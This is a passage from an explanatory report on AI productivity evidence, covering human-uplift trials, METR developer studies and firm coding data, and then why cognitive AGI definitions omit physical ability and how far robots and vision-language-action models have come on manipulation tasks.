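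Most of the benefit came from analytical and writing tasks. Merali calls the other tasks agentic because they required several steps with outside tools, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

| Effect | Analytical tasks | Multi-step tool tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in total earnings per minute from using AI | $1.58 | $0.34 |
| Gain in grade from using AI (out of 7) | 0.82 | 0.27 |
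| Fall in task time per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8% |

None of the three effects on tool tasks is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference in earnings between the two kinds of task is significant (*p* = 0.043), but the difference in grades isn't.

Across all tasks, each year of model progress reduced the time taken by 8%, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. That is slow compared with the rise in benchmark scores over the same period. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement to more computing power in training and 44% to better algorithms, but this split is very uncertain because the effect of computing power on time wasn't statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.31).

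Graders also marked the quality of answers that the models produced alone on the analytical tasks. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised those grades by about half a point, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, regardless of how good their model was. People using AI improved the drafts of weaker models but made the strongest models' work worse.

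Merali concludes that users limit how much a better model improves the finished work. The incentives make this more puzzling, because participants who submitted a strong model's answer unchanged would probably have earned the bonus and finished sooner. They may not have been able to tell that the answer was better than their edited version. They may also have given the model less of the task than it received when it worked alone. In either case, a company that bought the better model would have gotten the work done somewhat faster without improving its quality.

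The main caveat is that participants used a text chat window with few tools. A current agent could make the timeline and send the email, so the $0.34 figure is weak evidence of what such an agent would add. Merali acknowledges that the design may underestimate the gain from AI, particularly on the agentic tasks. It could also overestimate the gain in an ordinary office, because the tasks were short and nobody had to search through months of old messages or remember a correction from the week before. Merali's projection of these results to the productivity of the whole US economy requires several further assumptions.

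### Experienced developers with and without AI

METR's best-known trial found the opposite effect. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers didn't notice the slowdown and, on average, overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

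This result describes tools from early 2025, though people still cite it. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish a speed-up.

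METR thinks the developers probably were faster with AI by then, and that the trial underestimated the speedup. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common, and some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The data therefore left out the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

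METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Task times were also harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster therefore reflects both better tools and a different selection of tasks and people, and the trial can't separate their effects.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to account for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, but its author chose assumptions that push the estimate up and doesn't present it as a best guess.

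Workers' own estimates are far higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value because people with AI take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one.

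Even the lower estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

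### More code, but not much more software

A faster programmer doesn't necessarily make the team faster. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

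After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more sets of changes for review. But the number of tasks the firms completed and put into use hardly rose. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and Chen and Stratton can rule out one larger than 12%. They also didn't find that completed tasks had become longer, which could have hidden a rise in output.

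Review seems to have been the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and more changes needed revising. In the delegation formula, the agents reduced the effort of producing an attempt, but *v* increased and shifted to a different person. The programmer who delegates the work may gain a lot while a senior colleague has more to review.

Some firms may be doing much better than this average. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that a line of code is as good as it used to be. Others at METR disagree, and even Kwa doesn't think eight times the code means eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

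### Whether these frictions are shrinking

One objection is that much of this evidence describes older products. An agent that can use a computer could find the email about the discount without the manager's help, and an agent with a working memory would need to hear about the euros only once. Both abilities would lower *c* and raise *p*. If agents also made fewer mistakes per step, each small improvement would add a lot of finished jobs, because the gains compound across the steps of a job.

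*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Its tasks are mostly software, and the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the harder tasks with checkable answers. But these tests measure models working alone, and in Merali's trial the AI-only answers got much better without improving what people handed in.

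A newer trial is more relevant because it includes people. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot METR published on November 30, gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

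That is a much larger gain than Merali's 8% a year, and the two models were released less than a year apart. It also shows that people can get better results from a better model. The kind of task probably explains some of the difference. A program's running time is a single number, so participants could see at once whether the AI's latest version ran faster. In Merali's trial, participants had to judge the quality of a report themselves, and they seem to have done so poorly.

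The pilot compares one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI. Everyone did the same task, which had a clear goal and required no knowledge of a particular office. The pilot also doesn't test memory or computer use separately. Its results support the view that progress in models is now producing large gains for people on technical work that is easy to check, but they don't show whether the same is true for the sales manager's quote.

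Epoch AI's tests are closer to that case because the models could look for information themselves, but the models still fell short. Finding the right files therefore isn't the only difficulty, at least for work that depends on judgement.

Of all the work involved in using AI agents, checking their output may shrink the slowest. Better memory doesn't make a 60-page report quicker to read, and agents that can do longer jobs will produce more to check at a time. Firms could use AI reviewers, but the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was much too lenient. They could also check less as agents become more reliable, the way managers do with experienced staff. This would save a lot of time on work where mistakes do little harm. Where one missed error can waste hundreds of hours, a firm would need good evidence that the agent is reliable on the firm's own work before it stopped checking.

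## What is lost when the body is left out

The AI benchmarks and trials described so far all test work whose output a computer can store, such as a report, a 3D model or a piece of code. A lot of paid work has a physical result, such as a rewired house, a cooked meal or a patient who has taken the right medicine. A cognitive score covers at most the thinking in such work, so a forecaster needs to know which abilities the score omits and how much work depends on them.

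### The missing abilities

*Intelligence across humans and machines* (Da Silveira and Lopes, 2023) describes a fuller version of CHC theory than the one in the AGI score, with 16 broad abilities. One, psychomotor ability, covers strength, balance, aim, arm and hand steadiness, precise control, coordination of several limbs, and hand and finger dexterity. Others are touch, smell, speed of movement, and kinesthetic ability, which is the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving.

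The occupational database O\*NET lists 52 abilities that workers may need, of which 21 are cognitive, 12 are sensory, 10 are psychomotor (controlling and manipulating objects) and 9 are physical (such as strength, endurance and balance). So 31 of the 52, or about 60%, aren't cognitive. That percentage doesn't measure how much work is physical, because it depends on how finely the list divides each ability. The sensory group also covers sight, hearing and speech, and a model with a camera and a microphone already has some of those abilities.

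| Ability | Fuller CHC list | O\*NET | AGI definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stamina | No | Yes | No |
| Balance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hand and finger dexterity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Touch | Yes | No | No |
| Sense of body position | Yes | No | No |
| Reaction time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spatial reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Much manual work combines several of these abilities at the moment of contact with an object. Someone who picks up a paper cup of coffee between finger and thumb has to press hard enough for friction to hold it. Each finger needs a force of at least

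$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where *m* is the mass of the cup, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *μ* is the friction between skin and cup. With a 400-gram cup, that is about 4 newtons if the cup is dry (*μ* = 0.5) and about 10 if it is wet (*μ* = 0.2). If the cup collapses at 8 newtons, a pinch is enough for the dry cup, but the wet one needs support from below.

A wet cup and a dry one may look the same, but a person feels the wet one start to slip and adjusts their grip within a fraction of a second. A model could derive the formula for the required grip force in a physics exam, but a robot running that model could still drop the cup, because the formula is no use without the value of *μ*, the coefficient of friction.

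### What the AGI definition keeps

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately leave out kinesthetic abilities, which they associate with alternative frameworks such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. But the fuller CHC list also includes kinesthetic abilities, so choosing CHC as a basis didn't require them to leave these abilities out.

The history of the theory gives them some support. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, Kyllonen lists the eight broad abilities that Carroll proposed in 1993, none of which is a motor ability. Critics also complain that CHC has added too many abilities with too little justification. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, the latest version has 17 broad abilities, three of which, including touch, are unconfirmed.

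The US National Institutes of Health has a set of about 100 measures that covers motor ability and sensation as well as cognition and emotion, so a lack of human tests is not a good reason for leaving the body out.

Some tasks in the AGI definition come close to testing physical ability. A system has to rotate shapes mentally, pick the flat pattern that folds into a cube, and work out whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. Three of the speed tests measure how fast it reacts to a single signal, how fast it chooses between several responses, and how well it moves a pointer, for example by drawing as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. GPT-5 scored zero on all three and on visual reasoning.

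Even full marks on these tasks would be little evidence of physical skill. A person needs a working hand to draw circles with a mouse, but a model can send the pointer's coordinates directly to the computer. Similarly, GPT-5 got full marks for common sense, which includes knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but that doesn't require the ability to hold one.

Google DeepMind's framework goes a little further by including motor control. Burnell and colleagues say that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing. They leave out the details for now because it isn't clear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour.

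### The argument for grading only the mind

Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure an AI's cognitive ability separately from the equipment attached to it. If a company moved a model from a cheap robot arm to an expensive one, its score on a physical test might rise even though the model had learned nothing. Scaffolds already cause a similar problem, and a body would add more equipment that varies between tests.

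People with severe physical disabilities show that intelligence doesn't require the ability to do physical tasks such as making coffee. Stephen Hawking did theoretical physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) proposes a "Helen-Hawking model" of AGI, named after Hawking and the deaf and blind author Helen Keller. Such a system would have human-level cognition without human-level senses or dexterity, and could act on the world through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

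*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues say the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but shouldn't be required for AGI, because most existing definitions already focus on non-physical tasks and physical abilities seem to lag behind non-physical ones.

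The second reason is a weak one for a definition, because the fact that AI systems lag at an ability doesn't settle whether it belongs in the test. They also lag at long-term memory storage, yet Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10% of the score.

Morris and colleagues leave open the possibility that a system needs a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. But models without bodies have since scored very high on many cognitive tests, so those tests evidently don't require one. The models did learn from text and images made by people with bodies, which may have given them much of the benefit of having one.

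The disability argument may also count against the AGI definition's inclusion of sight and hearing. A deaf and blind person can be highly intelligent, yet the definition gives 20% of its total to visual and auditory processing. On a literal reading, Helen Keller would have lost most of those points. She learned language through touch, which the definition leaves out, as her teacher spelled words into her hand. The example shows that people can be intelligent without every sense or a full range of movement, but it doesn't explain why a test of the mind should include hearing and exclude touch.

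### The argument for including movement

To move a hand skilfully, the brain has to predict where a moving object will be, estimate its weight before lifting it, and correct the movement when the estimate is wrong. It learns to do this over years of practice. In people, psychomotor and cognitive ability also overlap considerably. On this view, motor control is a kind of computation, and a test that omits it covers only part of the mind.

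The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued since the 1980s that intelligence depends on sensing and acting in the real world, and that researchers who study reasoning alone skip most of the problem. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that "brain-centric" approaches to AGI often overlook how intelligence interacts with a body and its surroundings.

Evaluators can use remote control to tell whether a robot's body or its control is at fault. Suppose a robot fails to fold a shirt using its own software, but a person operating the same robot from another room succeeds. The motors and grippers must be good enough for the job, so the problem is in perception or control. An evaluator who excluded this failure because it was physical would miss a software problem.

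*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that ranking mental tasks above physical ones is a value judgement about which tasks matter. It criticises a 2023 framework for excluding physical tasks without explanation, since they seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones. Its example is a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee.

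A pass mark for the coffee test is easy to write, but running the test fairly is much harder. The tester needs a robot and many unfamiliar kitchens, and has to put everything back after each attempt. This may be partly why physical tests are rare. When the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked for benchmarks of robotic manipulation, it found none that comprehensively covered the two highest of its five levels of difficulty.

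Failing the coffee test also doesn't reveal which ability a machine lacks. It might not recognise a French press, might plan the steps in the wrong order or might be unable to open a stiff jar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a similar test for AGI with five tasks, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues say it's unclear whether passing all five would be enough to show that a system was an AGI.

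Some researchers avoid the dispute by giving the physical goal its own name. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) defines "Embodied AGI" as a system that can do diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world as well as a person can, and divides the path to it into five levels, like those for self-driving cars. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "Physical AGI" for a system that can act effectively in different environments and bodies, and learn new things without being redesigned for each task. These separate terms would let a company claim AGI without implying that its system could do physical work.

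### Defining intelligence and predicting work

The case for leaving out the body is fairly good if the aim is to define intelligence. Researchers can reasonably study reasoning and memory without also testing a robot's gripper, as long as they call the result a cognitive score. The argument about motor control shows that the boundary is partly arbitrary, but every test has to exclude some abilities.

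A high cognitive score is no more evidence that an AI can do physical work than Stephen Hawking's intelligence was evidence that he could repair a roof. If a robot fails to fix a leaking roof, the homeowner doesn't care whether the cause was its reasoning or its hands.

An employer who gives human roofers a reasoning test can assume they have ordinary memory and physical abilities. With an AI, the employer has to measure the physical abilities or find a person to do the physical work.

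OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the company probably didn't mean to include robotics, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, because the Charter dates from 2018 and a company can stop a research project without changing its long-term goal.

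The OECD designed its AI Capability Indicators to compare AI with the full range of abilities people use at work, including physical ones. Two of the nine scales cover manipulation and robotic intelligence, and the OECD rated the best robots at about level 2 of 5 on both as of November 2024. A robot at level 4 on the manipulation scale can unload a dishwasher. At level 5, it can help a person get dressed, which requires handling soft cloth around a moving body without hurting anyone.

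### How much work needs a body

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) provides a widely used estimate of work that doesn't require being in a particular place. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman wanted to know how much of the economy could continue under social distancing. They used two O\*NET surveys, one on working conditions and one on work activities. If an occupation required daily outdoor work, for example, or if operating vehicles or equipment was very important to it, they classified the whole occupation as impossible to do from home. They combined these classifications with the number of people in each occupation.

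They found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. These jobs account for 46% of wages, so on average they pay about 45% more than the others:

$$\frac{0.46/0.37}{0.54/0.63} \approx 1.45$$

The share is lower in poorer countries, according to the same classification applied to 85 other economies. A forecast that covers only computer-based work would therefore miss more of the jobs there.

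According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman estimate that people can plausibly do at most 37% of jobs entirely from home. Just over 5% of Americans actually worked from home before the pandemic.

The other 63% isn't all physical work. Some jobs have to be done in person because they involve dealing with the public, and many include hours of planning and paperwork. The method also gives one answer for a whole occupation, even though a nurse on a telephone advice line may work from home and a nurse on a hospital ward can't.

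### A nurse's shift

Cognitive and physical work can mix closely, as in hospital nursing. The table divides a 12-hour shift into seven typical tasks, with invented times.

| Task | Hours | Main kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write up patients' records | 3 | Cognitive |
| Plan care with doctors and other nurses | 2 | Cognitive |
| Explain treatment to patients and families | 1 | Cognitive |
| Check patients' condition | 2 | Mixed |
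| Prepare and give medicines, including drips | 2 | Mixed |
| Lift, turn and wash patients | 1.5 | Physical |
| Prepare rooms and equipment | 0.5 | Physical |

Half of this shift needs only a screen or a conversation. A good enough AI could take over much of the record-keeping, and a work benchmark could test how well it does this. GDPval, for example, includes tasks for registered nurses. A high score on those tasks would be evidence that an AI can produce a nurse's documents, but not that it can turn a patient who has just had surgery.

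The four mixed hours are the hardest to classify. To put in a drip, a nurse has to choose a suitable vein, often by pressing on the skin, then slide in a needle at the right angle and stop when the resistance changes. The nurse knows the anatomy beforehand but gets some of the information needed for the decision by touch during the task. An AI that watched through a camera could advise the nurse, but it wouldn't feel the vein.

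Checking a patient can work the same way. A monitor can send the heart rate to an AI, but a person has to press on a swollen leg or notice that the skin is cold and damp. Once someone has made those observations, a model may be very good at suggesting what is wrong. The hospital could then give some of the reasoning to an AI and keep the nurse for the examination.

Physical work also often has to be done at particular times. An AI could finish three hours of record-keeping in minutes, but a patient who needs turning every two hours still needs somebody there each time. A ward that saves half of each nurse's time therefore can't necessarily manage with half as many nurses.

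### Jobs, tasks, hours and wages

The share of work that needs a body depends on what an analyst counts. Suppose an economy has only two workers, a programmer and the nurse. The programmer works 40 hours a week from home at $60 an hour and has five tasks, all cognitive. The nurse works three 12-hour shifts like the one above, or 36 hours a week, at $40 an hour.

| Measure | Share that needs no physical work |
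| --- | --- |
| Jobs that people can do entirely from home | 50% |
| Wages paid for those jobs | 63% |
| Tasks that are mainly cognitive | 67% |
| Hours spent on those tasks | 76% |
| Wages paid for those hours | 81% |

All five percentages describe the same two people. Counting jobs gives the lowest share because one physical duty puts all of the nurse's work in the physical category. Counting hours raises the share because it includes the nurse's paperwork. Weighting by wages raises it further because the programmer earns more per hour.

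The task share is the easiest to change by accident. Splitting "lift, turn and wash patients" into three tasks would lower the share from 67% to 57% without changing anyone's work. O\*NET's task lists have the same weakness unless an analyst weights each task by its duration or importance.

The share of jobs is a good starting point for estimating how many people an AI without a body could replace completely. The share of hours is better for estimating how much time it could save, and the share of wages for estimating how much of the wage bill it could affect. None of these measures shows how much of the cognitive work AI can already do well. Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs and 46% of wages correspond to the first two rows, so the share of American working hours that needs no physical action could be considerably higher than 37%.

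Jobs that need a body also vary in how hard they are to automate. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the OECD's nine scales with each occupation's requirements to produce a gap index, in which a lower number means that current AI is closer to what the occupation needs. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports a gap of 2.0 for production occupations and 5.8 for legal ones. Much factory work repeats the same movements in controlled surroundings, which suits robots better than work in an unfamiliar kitchen does. Firefighters and anaesthetists are among the occupations furthest from what AI can do, partly because they need dexterity in unpredictable conditions.

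## How far robots have come with physical tasks

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been getting better at sensing and moving for perhaps a billion years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people still find it difficult.

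*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics AI company Physical Intelligence, gives examples of AI doing better at cognitive tasks than physical ones. The computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s needed a person to move its pieces, and so did AlphaGo when it beat a Go champion twenty years later. By 2025, language models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but couldn't write down the answers with a pencil. But in September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the results after five attempts astonishingly good.

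The paradox has held up much better for handling objects than for moving around. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February. Moving around was the most mature ability. Robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect underwater pipelines. Most tasks that involved handling or assembling objects were still in the laboratory.

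The paradox is also a poor guide to which manual tasks are hardest for a robot. People find it about equally easy to screw in a light bulb and to unscrew one. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Unscrewing is probably easier for the robot because the threads are already lined up.

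### Why dexterity is hard

Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The error can come from any joint. If the shoulder is one degree off, a hand 60 cm away is about 1 cm out of place, and errors at the elbow and wrist can add to that. The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot used in two of the tests below, has 29 joints.

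Forces also change abruptly on contact. Suppose the force between a robot's finger and a hard object rises by 10 newtons for each millimetre the finger moves past the point of contact. If the finger stops slightly short, it exerts no force, but if it goes 1 mm too far, it exerts 10 newtons, more than the 8 that would crush the paper cup in the earlier example. People use touch to control this force, but many robots have no sense of touch.

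Touch may matter less than roboticists assumed, though. In a set of household challenges called the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key in a lock and spread peanut butter using only cameras. The man who designed the challenges told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that he had expected both tasks to need force sensing. But the robots' average success rate on the Olympic tasks was only about 52%, and the one with the key took about five times as long as a person.

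Timing is another difficulty, especially for robots that have to balance. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The language models tested at Anthropic could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That is too slow to catch a cup that slips off a 1-metre counter, which hits the floor in less than half a second.

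Robot developers also have much less data. Language models learn from trillions of words that people had written for other reasons, but hardly anyone records the joint angles and forces involved in washing dishes. Companies therefore have to make much of their own data, often by having people operate robots remotely. Google researchers used 130,000 demonstrations to train RT-2, an influential robot model from 2023. If each demonstration took 30 seconds, they would total about 1,100 hours, or six months of full-time work for one person.

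A robot's mistakes during practice can break things, whereas a model that gets a million practice mathematics problems wrong wastes only computing time. Berman and colleagues asked Grok 4.1 Fast to walk a four-legged robot to a table. The model saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 walked the same robot into a trash can, caught one of its legs in the can and dragged the can for a couple of metres.

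### How a vision-language-action model works

Google researchers first used a language model only for planning. Their 2022 system, SayCan, could break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, and the language model supplied the knowledge that a placemat would make a poor rag. Other software had to turn each step into movement, which Williams says was the bigger bottleneck.

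With RT-2, the researchers trained one model to do both. They took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on robot demonstrations, and they called the result a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In one of Google's examples, a robot has to move a banana to the number 3. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The robot's camera takes a picture. Software converts the picture and the written instruction into the numerical form that the model processes.
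2. The pretrained network finds the banana, reads the numbers on the table and works out where the banana should go.
3. The model outputs numbers that describe the gripper's next movement.
4. A conventional program calculates which joint angles will put the gripper there, and the motors turn the joints.
5. The camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the banana is on the 3.

A common format for the output has seven numbers:

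$$a = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta\phi,\ \Delta\theta,\ \Delta\psi,\ g)$$

The first three shift the gripper in space, the next three rotate it, and *g* opens or closes it. Some models output joint angles instead.

The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later models often produce a short sequence of commands at once. If a model takes half a second to run and produces 25 commands each time, the robot can carry out 50 a second without pausing. But it may spend up to half a second on movements that no longer make sense, for example because the object it was reaching for has rolled away.

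For long tasks, developers often add a second, slower model that makes a plan, which the VLA model turns into movement. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this as a common design for humanoids. In Google DeepMind's (2025) version, the planner gives the VLA model each instruction in ordinary language. It can also search the web and estimate whether a step has succeeded.

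Pretraining on text and images teaches a model what a banana looks like and what "next to the sink" means, but the model needs robot data to learn how far a particular gripper moves on a given command and how hard it squeezes. It may not need much of this data for each new robot. Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its July models can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

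An experiment by Berman and colleagues comes close to separating the two kinds of learning. They had language models supervise a VLA model called MolmoAct on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed. On 40 standard tasks, every language model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct alone. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself, some language models succeeded at least occasionally, and Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. General reasoning seems to help most when a robot faces something outside its training, and it can interfere with tasks the robot has already learned.

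### General-purpose models at the controls

The same language models did badly when they moved the simulated arm without MolmoAct. The best completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks, although the researchers paused the simulation while the model was reasoning. Much of the difficulty was in judging where objects were. When Mythos Preview could place a cursor on the camera image and read off the distance at that point, its success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

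GPT-6 Astra came out two months later and did much better, though on different tasks. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI on real robots, gave it a robot arm and 20 attempts at each task. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that the model put a block in a bowl 19 times but solved a precision puzzle only twice. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 75% to nearly 100% for the block and from about 1% to 32% for the puzzle. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

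The puzzle required Astra to fit a round piece into a matching recess. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 explains in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that Astra set only where the gripper should go, while separate software worked out the joint movements. Another experiment tested whether Astra could directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second. Astra was too slow, and the run lasted 5 seconds.

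GPT-6 Astra's successor did much better on a larger test, the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 benchmark, in which two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. Over 480 trials, that is a rise from about 94 successes to 198, which is far too large to be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in this test before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

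Roboticists disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

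A third option is to combine the two kinds of model. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6 Astra shared control with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA model. Together they succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of the RoboDojo benchmark.

### A simulated humanoid and a real factory

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and pouring water through a coffee dripper. Each model got five practice runs at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task ten times, each time in a new room with different lighting and details.

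| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes were very unevenly spread across tasks. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each of four tasks, which were the toy piano, the abacus, fitting a part to a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking the robot to a goal. Every other model also had a perfect score on the walking task. In the other 60 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 21 times. No model finished the laundry task with even one item in the washing machine, and across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

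Robocurve's founders warn on Y Combinator's website that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in the real world. They sell tests on real robots, so they have a reason to emphasise this, but cloth and water are very hard to simulate accurately.

The best-known recent factory result is Google DeepMind's. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the company's newest VLA model on November 10. The model ran on Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the right containers (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). A planning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind reports a 96% success rate.

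This was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind hasn't published the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was running. It's also unclear whether the 96% refers to single brackets or complete sets. If it refers to single brackets and a car needs 20 of them, the robot would get the whole set right about 44% of the time.

Even so, doing this on a working production line is stronger evidence of usefulness than a higher laboratory score would be. The company also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

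### Whether better cognitive scores mean better control

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) has the best available data on this. Playground, which evaluates robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into a Robot Intelligence Index. Its ratings work like chess ratings. If one model has a lead of *Δ* points over another, the odds that it will get the higher score on the same benchmark are

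$$\text{odds} = 10^{\Delta/400}$$

Language models now hold the top two places in the robot ratings, ahead of every model built for robots. Playground compared the ratings of 21 language models with their results on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81. Coding skill is a natural predictor because these models control robots by writing code. But some of the correlation probably reflects release dates, as in Zhu's study of academic and economic benchmarks.

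The newest models don't fit the pattern well. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict based on models released before October, which makes its odds about nine times better. Claude Fable 5.2's rating is 190 points higher than predicted, which makes its odds about three times better. Also accounting for Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index barely changes these figures.

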